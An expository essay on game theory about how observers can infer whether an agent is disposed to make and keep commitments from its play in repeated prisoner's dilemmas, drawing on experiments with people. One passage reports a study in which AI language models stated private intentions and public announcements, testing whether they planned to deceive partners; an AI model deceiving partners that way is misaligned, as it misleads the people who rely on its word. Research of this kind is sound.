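# Inferring an agent's commitment dispositions from its play in repeated games

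## What is a commitment disposition, and what would it take to observe one?

In game theory, an agent makes a commitment when it binds itself to a course of play. Its commitment disposition is its standing tendency to make or avoid commitments, and to keep or drop them when dropping them would bring a higher payoff. This disposition is hard to study because an observer sees only the agent's conduct. Suppose that two agents have each cooperated with the same partner for ten rounds. One has bound itself to cooperate and would continue even if defecting brought a higher payoff. The other has made no commitment and is waiting for a better moment to defect. A partner deciding how much to risk in the eleventh round needs to know which of the two it faces, but it cannot tell from the first ten because both agents played identically.

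### The game and the rule behind the play

A repeated game is a series of rounds in which the same players face the same choice, each learning after every round what the other did. The best-known choice of this kind is the prisoner's dilemma, on which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* cites a count of more than a thousand articles from the 1960s and 1970s alone. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Let the payoffs be these, with the agent's own payoff first:

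| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Agent defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent earns more in that round by defecting, whatever the partner does. It gets 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The partner faces the same payoffs, so if both defect for this reason, each earns 1 when they could have earned 5 by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other would also be worse than cooperating, since alternating between 6 and 0 averages only 3 per round.

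A history is the record of both players' actions up to a given round. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are four possible histories after one round and sixteen after two. A strategy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history, including histories that never occur. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) formally defines it as a mapping from histories to mixed actions, which are probability distributions over the available actions. Two common strategies in this literature are tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last action, and grim trigger, which cooperates until the partner defects once and then defects forever. Against a partner that never defects, the two are observationally equivalent because they produce the same actions in every round.

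Grim trigger can also sustain cooperation when nobody has committed to anything. Suppose that the partner plays it, that the game has no fixed end, and that the agent values each round at a fraction δ of the one before. Cooperating forever is worth 5/(1 − δ). Defecting now brings 6, followed by 1 in every later round, which is worth 6 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is 1/5 or more, so the agent needs little patience. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) proves a more general result for two agents that have agreed on a contract and will keep meeting forever. If they are patient enough, grim trigger sustains an equilibrium in which both comply in every episode. A sufficiently patient agent with no scruples about defecting could therefore have produced all ten rounds of cooperation.

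A disposition is broader than a strategy because it covers what an agent would do across circumstances, including requests and temptations it has not yet faced. A temptation is a round in which breaking a commitment would give the agent a higher payoff than keeping it, even after counting later consequences. The simplest example is a round that both players know is the last, where defecting earns 6 instead of 5 and the other player has no later round in which to retaliate. Against grim trigger, an agent that defects with two rounds left earns 6 and then 1, for a total of 7, while an agent that waits until the last round earns 5 and then 6, for a total of 11. An agent that is willing to defect may therefore cooperate for a long time first.

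### Why an agent would bind itself

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that giving up options can be a source of strength, because "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows that the buyer would go higher, so simply refusing to do so is unconvincing. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so he really would refuse to pay it. The seller must either accept $16,000 or forgo the sale to him.

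The bet works only if the seller knows of it. It fails if the seller can find the third party and pay for the buyer's release, and there is no sale if the seller has meanwhile bound himself to $19,000. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* rather than the book itself. He said he then saw it at work for five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

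In the prisoner's dilemma, a unilateral commitment like the buyer's can't bring the players to mutual cooperation. If the agent commits to cooperating, the partner can get 6 by defecting, and if the agent commits to defecting, the partner's best reply is still to defect. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) makes this point when describing the economist Ludovic Renou's 2009 model, in which each player first restricts its own actions and then plays. Mutual cooperation can be stable if each player commits to cooperating on the condition that the other does too.

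A conditional commitment binds its maker to an action that depends on what others do, or on what they have committed to do. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a retailer that advertises a price of $500 and promises to match any competitor. The paper also presents the prisoner's dilemma as a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. With the payoffs above, a spouse facing a flexible lawyer gets 5 by hiring a flexible one and 1 by hiring a tough one. Hiring a flexible lawyer also does at least as well as every alternative against anything else the other spouse might choose. Both spouses therefore have good reason to hire flexible lawyers, who then cooperate even though the game is played only once.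 The paper's theorem extends this result to any two-player game. With a rich enough set of voluntary commitment devices, any feasible pair of payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

Conditional commitments need careful wording because they can fail to determine an outcome. If two retailers each commit to undercutting the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both commitments. If two players each commit to matching the other, they might both cooperate or both defect, and their commitments don't settle which. Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by having each commitment device respond to the other device (the text of the advertisement, for example) rather than to the action it produces. Repeated play can also avoid it, since tit-for-tat and grim trigger respond to earlier rounds. But an agent can follow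 tit-for-tat without having committed to it, since it may simply find the rule profitable for the time being.

### Committing agents and satisfying agents

Two different dispositions could explain why an agent cooperates with a partner who wants it to. A committing agent is disposed to bind itself to a course of play and to keep to it even when deviating would increase its payoff. A satisfying agent is disposed to do what its partner requests. These are working definitions, not established terms, and "satisfying" is different from "satisficing", which means settling for a good enough payoff. *Satisfaction and Regret in Stackelberg Games* (2024) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower replies to it, but there "satisfaction" concerns how well a player itself fares, not whether it grants requests.

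Neither disposition implies the other. An example is the final round of a game of known length, where the partner is going to cooperate, so defection yields 6 and cooperation yields 5. We assume the agent will defect unless one of the two dispositions stops it. In one version, the agent pledged at the start to cooperate to the end, and the partner now asks for nothing. In the other, the agent has pledged nothing, and the partner asks it to cooperate.

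| Kind of agent | Earlier pledge, no request | No pledge, partner requests cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Committing and satisfying | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Committing only | Cooperates | Defects |
| Satisfying only | Defects | Cooperates |
| Neither | Defects | Defects |

All four kinds occur in ordinary trade. A supplier is both committing and satisfying if it agrees to a customer's request to hold its price for a year and does so even when the market rises. It is committing only if it publishes a fixed price list unprompted, keeps to it when costs go up, and refuses every request for longer credit. It is satisfying only if it gives each customer the terms he asks for today but promises nothing about future terms. It is neither if it charges the highest price it can get each day, ignores customers' requests, and makes no promises.

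The two dispositions can also conflict. Suppose an agent has bound itself to grim trigger for ten rounds, and the partner defects in round four and then asks for a fresh start. An agent that is committing but not satisfying refuses. It defects in the six remaining rounds and, if the partner does the same, earns 6 in total instead of the 30 it would have earned from renewed cooperation. If an agent is both committing and satisfying, the definitions do not determine what it does, and two such agents might well act differently.

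### Making a commitment, keeping it, and being disposed to

Calling an agent "committed" may mean that it made a commitment, that it kept one, or that it is disposed to make and keep them, and these claims need different evidence.

Making a commitment is an event, and an announcement is some evidence that it happened, but an agent can bind itself silently or announce a course of play without being bound to it. Even when self-binding is visible, it may not be deliberate. Schelling describes union officials who stir up their members to insist on $2 and so can no longer settle for less, but he says an observer can seldom tell with confidence whether people use such a tactic by calculation, intuition or accident. Experiments can provide somewhat better evidence. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had AI language models play repeated games in which each model privately stated an intention,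 made a public announcement and then acted. The researchers could then check whether a model had already planned to depart from its announcement.

Whether an agent kept its commitment depends on what it had committed to. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which players may also leave. A player that accepts a commitment and then leaves has broken it if the commitment was to cooperate, but has kept it if the commitment was only not to defect. The paper distinguishes eighteen strategies by whether a player accepts a commitment beforehand, what it does under one, and what it does without one. Some strategies accept and then defect. Three accept and then cooperate, and these differ only in what they do without a commitment, so an observer who sees them only under a commitment cannot tell them apart.

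An agent may also keep a commitment for reasons that have little to do with its character. Once Schelling's buyer has placed his bet, he does better financially by holding out for $16,000. A reward for compliance, like the one in the model with eighteen strategies, can have the same effect. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) considers commitments that are irrevocable and can depend on the content of other agents' commitments. We may learn something about such an agent from its decision to bind itself, but we learn nothing more from its later compliance, because it has no opportunity to break the commitment.

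The claim about disposition goes furthest, because it covers rounds that nobody has played. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, a philosophical essay, classifies agents by whether they comply with a norm and whether they are committed to it. It calls compliance without commitment "mere conformance". A committed agent may still violate the norm, and is then open to blame. On this view, neither compliance nor a violation is conclusive evidence of whether an agent is committed, which seems right for repeated games as well. Following the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, the essay also requires a readiness for self-criticism or something like it, whereas the working definition of a committing agent requires only that the agent would act in certain ways.

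A disposition to keep commitments also differs from the ability to make others believe in them. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to give others a model of its future behaviour that matches its own model of itself, and acknowledges that this departs from the usual meaning. The usual meaning is closer to what she calls commitment mechanisms, which are ways of binding oneself that outsiders can see, such as throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. An agent might have the disposition without the ability, in which case it would keep its word but others would have no grounds to expect it to.

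To observe a committing agent's disposition, one would want to see the agent bind itself, remain free to break the commitment, be tempted to do so, and hold firm, preferably more than once. To learn whether the agent is also satisfying, one would want to see its partner ask for something the agent had neither committed to nor wanted to do anyway. A commitment that nobody requested does not provide this test. Even these observations would not rule out other explanations. An agent that cared as much about its partner's payoff as its own would cooperate in both columns of the table above, since 5 and 5 make more than 6 and 0, without necessarily having either disposition. A harsher commitment would distinguish this altruist from a committing agent. If both agents had pledged to play grim trigger and the partner defected once, the altruist would go back to cooperating and the committing agent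 would not.

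## How much of a strategy does play against one partner reveal?

Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation all produce the same record against a partner that never defects. That partner could play a hundred rounds and still not know which of the three the agent was using.

Two strategies are equivalent against one partner if they produce the same history with that partner, and equivalent against every partner if they produce the same history whatever the other player does. *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2016) points out that strategies equivalent against every partner can differ only after histories that the agent's own play rules out. If an agent's strategy is to open with cooperation, for example, no partner will see what it would have done after opening with defection. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are equivalent against a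 partner that always cooperates, but not against every partner. If a partner defects once and then cooperates, tit-for-tat returns to cooperation, while grim trigger keeps defecting.

### Counting the plans that fit the record

We can count how much stays hidden if we assume that the agent never randomises and never makes a mistake. In a three-round game, a strategy must give 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 answers, one for each history that can precede a round. But the strategy itself fixes the agent's earlier actions, so only the partner's can vary. Weinstein and Yildiz therefore describe a plan in reduced form, as a set of answers to the partner's past actions. Three rounds require seven answers (C stands for cooperate and D for defect):

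| Partner's actions so far | Unconditional cooperation | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Does a partner that always cooperates see the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C | C | C | Yes |
| C | C | C | C | Yes |
| D | C | D | D | No |
| C, C | C | C | C | Yes |
| C, D | C | D | D | No |
| D, C | C | C | D | No |
| D, D | C | D | D | No |

Each answer can be C or D, so there are 2⁷ = 128 plans. One play of the game shows three answers, one for each round, and leaves four open, so 2⁴ = 16 plans still fit the record. This number is the same whatever the partner does. A partner that opens with defection sees how the agent answers D, but not how it would have answered C.

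A plan for T rounds specifies an action for each of the 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T − 1) = 2^T − 1 possible sequences of the partner's past actions, and one play reveals T of the specified actions. In a ten-round game, 1,013 of the 1,023 actions remain unseen, so 2¹⁰¹³ plans fit the record, a number with 305 digits. The share of the plan revealed falls as the game gets longer, from three sevenths in three rounds to less than 1% in ten.

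Most of these plans are bizarre, and an observer could reasonably give them little weight, but the record of play does not itself justify doing so. Suppose the game continues after ten rounds of mutual cooperation. Exactly half of the plans that fit those rounds cooperate in the eleventh, and half defect, because those rounds don't determine the eleventh move. An observer who gave every plan equal weight would have learned nothing about the next move. To expect more cooperation, the observer must assume that some plans are more likely than others.

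Experience with similar agents can support such an assumption. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) had people state their strategies, and most of the strategies they chose were always defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. If the agent is a person much like those subjects, ten rounds of cooperation make an eleventh likely. But the partner still can't tell from those rounds whether the agent is playing tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

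### Agents that react only to the last round

If an agent's action depends only on what the two players did in the last round, its strategy consists of a first action and a response to each of the four possible outcomes. There are 2⁵ = 32 such strategies. An observer who knows that the agent uses one of them can identify which one in five rounds if the first four rounds produce all four outcomes.

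For example, suppose the partner plays D, D, C, C and the agent plays C, D, D, C, C. The agent opens with cooperation, defects after the partner alone defected and after both defected, and cooperates after it alone defected and after both cooperated. Tit-for-tat is the only one of the 32 rules that does this.

Without the assumption that the agent reacts only to the last round, the same record no longer identifies the agent's strategy. A five-round plan contains 31 answers, one for each sequence of partner moves it could face. The record shows only five of them, so 2²⁶ plans, or about 67 million, fit it. One of these plans belongs to an agent that fixed its five actions in advance and ignored its partner. Only the assumption rules this agent out, because its play is the same.

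Unbroken mutual cooperation reveals less, even among the 32 rules. Ten rounds of it show only the agent's first action and its response to mutual cooperation. The other three responses remain unknown, so eight rules fit. But all eight prescribe cooperation in the next round, so the observer can predict the agent's next action without knowing its rule. In *Heuristics in experiments with infinitely large strategy spaces*, Andersen and de Peretti (2020) use a related idea to predict trading in ten laboratory markets. They look for moments when many of the possible strategies would prescribe the same trade whatever the price did in the meantime. In the simplest case, where a clear price bubble formed, their predictions of the price's direction were all correct.

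A record can disprove the assumption but cannot confirm it. If the agent responds differently to the same outcome on two occasions, it remembers more than the last round, randomises or has made a mistake. Even when the record is consistent, there is reason to doubt the assumption for people. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player's intended action was sometimes switched to the opposite one. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, the successful strategies were lenient and did not retaliate for a first defection. An agent that overlooks one defection and punishes a second must remember more than one round, so none of the 32 rules describes it.

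An analyst could instead consider every strategy that a machine with a few internal states could carry out, a remedy that Andersen and de Peretti attribute to earlier work. This includes some lenient strategies but excludes any that need a longer memory than the machine has. Any finite list of candidates makes identification easier but may leave out the agent's actual strategy.

### What mistakes bring to light

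Two players who intend to cooperate will sometimes defect by accident, which leads to outcomes that don't occur during unbroken cooperation. If the partner slips, it sees how the agent responds to a defection. If the agent slips, the partner sees how the agent behaves after departing from its own plan, a situation the partner could not have created through its own choices.

One version of grim trigger defects forever once the partner has defected, and another defects forever once either player has. Without mistakes, the two play identically against every partner, because neither is ever the first to defect. But if the agent defects by accident while the partner cooperates, the first version goes back to cooperating and the second never does.

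Kim, Choi and Baek (2021), in *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, work out how much mistakes reveal when players react only to the last round. They leave out the first action, which makes no difference in the long run, so there are 16 possible rules. Everyone in a population uses the same rule, and each intended action comes out as its opposite with a small probability ε. An observer watches many pairs, sees each pair's last outcome and next actions, and tries to infer the rule. The table shows seven of the 16 rules:

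| Rule | Both cooperated | Only partner defected | Only agent defected | Both defected | How often two users both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | A quarter of the time |
| Unconditional cooperation | C | C | C | C | Almost always |
| Defect only if both defected | C | C | C | D | Almost always |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C | D | D | C | Almost always |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | Almost never |
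| One-round grim trigger | C | D | D | D | Almost never |
| Cooperate only if the actions differed | D | C | C | D | Almost never |

Tit-for-tat is easy to identify because it recovers poorly from mistakes. After one slip, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, each copying the other's last action. This continues until another slip moves them back to mutual cooperation or into mutual defection, where they stay until a further slip. In the long run all four outcomes are equally common, so a moderate number of observations shows how the strategy responds to each.

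Win-stay-lose-shift keeps an action that went well and changes one that went badly. After a mistake, two players using this rule both defect for one round and then cooperate again. Unconditional cooperators return to cooperation at once. Because these rules repair mistakes quickly, an observer seldom sees situations where they differ. Kim and colleagues find that distinguishing the three rules that almost always cooperate takes far more than 1/ε observations, where ε is the error rate. If one action in a thousand goes wrong, that is far more than a thousand observations. The three rules that almost never cooperate are equally hard to distinguish.

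An observer may be able to respond well to a rule without identifying it. Of the nine rules outside the table, seven are as easy to identify as tit-for-tat. The other two are hard to tell apart, but always defecting is the best reply to both. The three cooperative rules that look alike are a bigger problem because they call for different replies. Always defecting is the best reply to unconditional cooperation, but win-stay-lose-shift is the best reply to itself when a player gives up little enough by cooperating.

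The observer in this model watches many pairs that have been playing for a long time, an advantage that a partner in a single game lacks. In a new game, two tit-for-tat players both cooperate until one of them slips. If each action goes wrong 1% of the time, the chance that both players get through ten rounds without a slip is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. In that case the partner has seen only cooperation, which any of the other cooperative rules would also have produced.

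Even when mistakes do occur, an observer can choose only among the strategies it considers, however good its statistical method is. The experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues seemed to show that many people played strategies from the tit-for-tat family. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalyzed the same data with another candidate strategy, which they call Payback. If one player alone defects, Payback has the other defect once while the offender cooperates, and then both return to cooperation. Without mistakes, two Payback players look like two tit-for-tat players. After a slip, the two pairs look the same for one more round. Then the Payback players return to cooperation, while the tit-for-tat players continue to take turns defecting. Bigoni and colleagues found that Payback accounts for most of the support that the earlier analysis had given to tit-for-tat.

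An agent may also respond differently to an accident than to a deliberate defection. Rand and Fudenberg had people play a game in which actions sometimes went wrong but each player could see what the other had intended. Most players responded only to the intention. So if an agent forgives a partner that it knows slipped, that may be weak evidence of how it would treat a partner that meant to defect. Game theorists often call accidental departures from a strategy "trembles", although Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Player-Compatible Equilibrium*, interpret trembles as deliberate experiments to test how others would respond.

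### Wrong beliefs that play never corrects

If nobody slips or experiments, a partner can be wrong about the agent forever. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) formalizes this possibility. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others. Those beliefs are correct about everything that happens but may be wrong about situations that never arise. The players have no reason to change them, because nothing they see contradicts them.

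Fudenberg and Levine illustrate this in *Whither Game Theory?* (2016) with a simple model of American monetary policy in the 1960s. The central bank chooses high or low inflation, and consumers respond with high or low unemployment. The bank gets a payoff of 2 if unemployment is low and another 1 if inflation is low. Consumers would choose low unemployment either way, so low inflation would bring the bank 3. But the bank believes that low inflation would cause high unemployment, leaving it with 1. It therefore chooses high inflation and gets the 2 it expected, and because it never tries low inflation, it never discovers its mistake.

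The same thing can happen in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the agent would cooperate whatever its partner did, but the partner believes the agent is playing grim trigger. If the partner values each round at least a fifth as much as the one before, its best response to this belief is to cooperate forever. Suppose the agent also believes the partner is playing grim trigger, so that its own cooperation is a best response too. Both players then cooperate in every round, as both expected. The partner could have earned 6 in each round by defecting, but it earns 5 because it wrongly expects the agent to punish defection.

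A partner that made the opposite mistake, believing that a grim-trigger agent would put up with anything, would defect and discover its error in the next round. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) draw the same contrast for economic policy in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*. A bad policy adopted because of a false belief produces evidence against that belief, but no such evidence appears when a false belief prevents a good policy. In a repeated game, then, a partner that overestimates how severely the agent would punish it can stay wrong for much longer than one that underestimates this. People may be prone to overestimating punishment. In the experiment described in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, subjects inferred strategies from records of play and tended to choose one that punishes when several fitted a record equally well.

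Fudenberg and Levine note that patient players will experiment enough to learn what follows a single departure from their usual play, but can keep false beliefs about what follows two or more. A partner can mistake tit-for-tat for grim trigger in this way. Both strategies punish a defection in the next round, so a partner that expects grim trigger and defects once will see what it expected. It will discover its mistake only if it then cooperates while the agent is still punishing it, which seems pointless if it believes the punishment will never end.

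In the model by Kim and colleagues, uncertainty about other players' rules can allow cooperation to replace universal defection, which would be stable if everyone knew everyone's rule. An observer that sees almost nothing but defection cannot tell which of the three uncooperative rules the population is using. If it considers them equally likely, its best choice is win-stay-lose-shift, provided that the cost of cooperating is less than 16/33 of the benefit to the other player. This condition holds for the payoffs used here, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5.

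But this result depends on what the observer initially considers likely. An observer who was nearly certain that the others always defect would keep defecting too. Win-stay-lose-shift is the best reply to only one of the three uncooperative rules, that of cooperating only if the last actions differed. That is a strange way to play, and the strategies that Dal Bó and Fréchette's subjects mostly chose give little reason to consider it as likely as always defecting.

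A player that knows what the other player wants can also reason about situations it has never seen. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine developed a version of self-confirming equilibrium in which players use information about their opponents' payoffs in this way. The central bank in the example would have corrected its mistake if it had known that consumers prefer low unemployment at any rate of inflation. But this reasoning is less reliable when the other player may be a committing agent, because a partner that knows the agent's payoffs perfectly would still need to know what the agent had committed to do.

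## What does a commitment that nobody requested show?

An agent can help its partner by announcing what it has committed to do. Suppose it opens a repeated prisoner's dilemma by saying, unasked, that it will cooperate as long as its partner does. The partner now knows the agent's stated plan but still has to judge what kind of agent would volunteer that plan.

Any of the four kinds of agent could make a commitment that nobody requested. An agent that is neither committing nor satisfying might make one because a reassured partner is likely to cooperate, which earns the agent 5 a round until the last, when it can defect and take 6. An agent that is satisfying only might make one because it guesses that this is what the partner wants. If the partner also learns that the agent has really bound itself and will keep its word under temptation, only the two committing kinds remain. One of them also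 does what its partners request and the other doesn't, but the partner can't tell which it is facing because it has requested nothing.

### Anticipating what the partner would ask

Most partners would welcome this commitment, so the agent may have been anticipating a request. Melkonyan, Zeitoun and Chater (2021) argue in *The Cognitive Foundations of Tacit Commitments* that people often bind themselves in a similar way. On their account, people are tacitly committed to a course of action when it is clear that they would have agreed on it if they had discussed it. Someone who borrows a pen at a bank to sign a cheque knows without being told that she must return it.

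Melkonyan and colleagues call the underlying reasoning virtual bargaining. Each party imagines negotiating with the other and judges a possible bargain by how it would fare if both kept the bargain or if the other selfishly broke it, whichever is worse. Two farmers who need help with their harvests would therefore help each other on alternate days, since a farmer whose neighbour cheats on the last day loses only that day's help. If they brought in one farmer's whole crop first, the other could lose much more.

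The agent's conditional pledge does well by this standard. In a ten-round game, the agent earns 50 if its partner cooperates throughout. A selfish partner would do best by defecting only in the last round, which would still leave the agent with 45. A pledge to cooperate unconditionally could leave the agent with nothing. An agent that reasoned this way might well settle on the conditional pledge before its partner asked for anything.

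An agent may make a commitment nobody requested because it expects its partner to ask for it. That explanation is less plausible when the partner would not have wanted the commitment. For example, no seller would have asked Schelling's house buyer to bind himself to paying at most $16,000. But an unwelcome commitment doesn't show that the agent refuses requests. The same buyer might still agree at once if the seller asked to move out a month later.

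### Committing because it pays

An agent may also volunteer a commitment because committing has brought it good payoffs in the past. Airiau and Sen (2006), in *Learning to Commit in Repeated Games*, designed agents that learn to commit in this way. At the start of a round, each agent says whether it wants to commit to an action. If only one does, its commitment is irrevocable, and the other sees it before choosing a reply. If both do, a random draw decides which one commits, and if neither does, they choose simultaneously. Each agent sees its own payoffs and its partner's actions, but not its partner's payoffs, and learns from experience what payoff to expect from each option, including committing. Airiau and Sen assume that the partner always chooses the reply with the highest payoff for itself in the current round.

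In one game, the agent earns 2 and its partner earns 3 without commitments. If the agent commits to its other action, the partner's best reply gives the agent 3 and the partner 4, so the partner would gladly have requested this commitment. In another game, the agent earns 2 and the partner earns 4 without commitments. A commitment by the agent changes these payoffs to 3 and 2, so the partner would have asked the agent not to make it. In both games, the agent's motive is to raise its own payoff from 2 to 3, and it doesn't know what its partner earns. An observer who saw only the first game could easily mistake the agent for an accommodating one.

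Airiau and Sen tested the protocol on 57 two-player games, each lasting 10,000 rounds. It made both players better off in five games, compared with the same learning method without commitments. The players failed in only two of the 57 games to reach an outcome that neither could improve on without making the other worse off. One of these was the prisoner's dilemma, in which the partner exploits any commitment to cooperate. The committed agent gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get from mutual defection, so an agent that learns from its payoffs has no reason to keep volunteering commitments.

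The protocol doesn't allow a conditional pledge like the one in our example. An agent of this kind might make such a pledge if it could, because the pledge could benefit it. But agents in the protocol can't break a commitment or receive a request, so a record of their commitments would fit all four kinds of agent.

### Weighing one kind against the other

Suppose the partner has established that the agent is committing and wants to know whether it is also satisfying. The partner first gives "committing only" and "both" a probability of 1/2 each. After seeing what the agent does, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds by the ratio of how likely each kind of agent was to do that. If both kinds make unrequested commitments equally often, seeing one gives a ratio of 1 and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

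The two kinds of agent may well commit unasked at different rates. An agent that is happy to do what its partner requests may wait to hear what the partner wants. If it commits unasked with probability 0.3, and a committing-only agent does so with probability 0.6, then an unrequested commitment raises the probability of "committing only" to 2/3. But an agent that anticipates requests may be more likely to commit unasked than one that ignores its partner's wishes. If the two rates were reversed, the probability of "both" would rise to 2/3 instead. The partner therefore can't tell which hypothesis the commitment supports without knowing something about agents of each kind.

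A different request, one that would lower the agent's payoff, would help more. The partner might ask the agent to cooperate in a round in which the partner intends to defect, which would give the agent 0 instead of 1. The agent promised to cooperate only while its partner does, so the pledge doesn't cover this request. Suppose a committing-only agent would grant it with probability 0.1, and an agent with both dispositions with probability 0.9.

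| | Committing only | Both |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance of committing unasked | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Probability after the unrequested commitment | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Chance of granting the costly request | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Probability after the agent grants it | 0.18 | 0.82 |

If the agent refuses, the odds become 18 to 1 in favour of "committing only", a probability of about 0.95. The partner would gain nothing by asking the agent to keep cooperating as long as the partner does, since both kinds of agent would do that anyway.

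### Promises that people volunteer and promises that others request

Experiments with people give some idea of how these rates might differ. In *Elicited vs. voluntary promises*, Ismayilov and Potters (2017) had pairs of subjects play a game in which a "trustor" could either end the game with €5 for each of them or leave the outcome to a "trustee". The trustee could either keep €14 and leave the trustor nothing, or take €10 and roll a die that gave the trustor €12 five times out of six. In 84 pairs, the trustor could write to the trustee beforehand and the trustee could reply. In another 31, only the trustee could write.

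When trustors asked for a promise, or just asked the trustee to roll, 58 of 61 trustees promised to roll. When trustors could have asked but didn't, 14 of 23 trustees promised, and when they had no way to ask, 21 of 30 did. Many people who would make a promise on request seem not to volunteer one, which fits the idea that an accommodating agent may wait for its partner to speak.

Trustees kept about half of their promises whether or not anyone had requested them (29 of 58 requested promises and 18 of 35 volunteered ones). With so few promises, though, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points in either direction.

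Almost everyone agreed to promise because agreeing cost nothing, while keeping the promise cost €4. A partner therefore learns little when an agent promises on request. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2010), in *Promises and cooperation*, found a similar pattern on a television game show in which two players faced a prisoner's dilemma for high stakes. The 40% of players who volunteered a promise to cooperate were 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate than those who did not. Promises that players made when the presenter asked for them did not predict whether they would cooperate. This result may not apply to requests from a partner, who has more at stake in the answer than a presenter does.

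A volunteered promise can be informative even if it doesn't influence the person who makes it. Ismayilov and Potters (2016), in *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, found that trustees who wrote a promise were more trustworthy than those who didn't, even when the trustor never received it. But average cooperation did not fall when the experimenters allowed only messages without promises. Ismayilov and Potters concluded that cooperators are simply more likely to send promises. By Bayes' rule, that difference makes a promise useful evidence about the person who sends it.

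An observer should be more careful about interpreting silence. The working paper *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation* (Casal, Mittone and Ploner, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,003 online participants in chains of five. Each player in turn could take points for herself and end the game, or pass. If everyone passed, each player earned 30 points. In some versions, players could send the person before them a promise to take or to pass.

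When the rules required a promise, 81% of players promised to pass. When promising was optional, 60% did so if it was free and 27% did so if it cost 5 points. Players kept these promises 77.6%, 80.9% and 82.1% of the time, respectively, and the differences were not significant. Silent players passed 39.2% of the time when a promise was free and 51.6% of the time when it cost 5 points. So an agent that doesn't volunteer a commitment may still be quite likely to cooperate, especially if committing is expensive.

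### Keeping a commitment when breaking it would pay

After the agent makes its pledge, the partner can watch whether the agent keeps it. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger for ten rounds. Even an agent that cares only about its own payoff cooperates in the first nine, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 in each of those rounds, and the odds that the agent is committed to its pledge don't change.

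The last round is different because the agent is tempted to defect. Suppose a committing agent would cooperate there with probability 0.9 and any other agent with probability 0.1. If the partner initially thought the two types equally likely, seeing the agent cooperate in the last round would raise the probability that it is committing to 0.9.

Real promises under temptation distinguish people less sharply. *Promises on the go* reports a field experiment at a cafeteria in which 63% of German students kept a promise to pay back at least half of the €4 they had received, although breaking it had no foreseeable consequences for them. In a control group that had made no promise, 22% paid money back. If the two groups were otherwise alike, up to about a third of the students who kept their promise would have paid money back without making one.

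An average rate of promise-keeping can also hide how much temptation people faced. In the game that Casal and colleagues used, the fourth player could take 40 points and the fifth could take 50, but neither could earn more than 30 by passing. The second player could take only 20, so she stood to gain by passing if everyone after her passed too. A kept promise from the fifth player is therefore better evidence of a disposition to keep promises than one from the second, but the rates above combine all positions.

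### Agents that differ only in their reply to a proposal

Some evolutionary models contain agents that an observer can tell apart only by proposing an agreement to them. Han, Pereira and Santos (2012), in *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation*, study a population of players who meet in pairs for a single prisoner's dilemma and tend to imitate whoever earns more. There are four strategies:

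| Strategy | Asks the other player to commit? | Commits when asked? | Action in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing cooperator | Yes | Yes | Cooperates |
| Plain cooperator | No | Yes | Cooperates |
| Open defector | No | No | Defects |
| False committer | No | Yes | Defects |

A proposing cooperator pays a small cost to arrange an agreement. If the other player refuses to commit, as an open defector does, the two don't play and the other player gets nothing. If the other player commits and then defects, as a false committer does, it must pay compensation. Open defectors and false committers act the same way and earn the same payoffs against every other strategy, so an observer could tell them apart only by seeing how they respond to a proposal, and one proposal would be enough.

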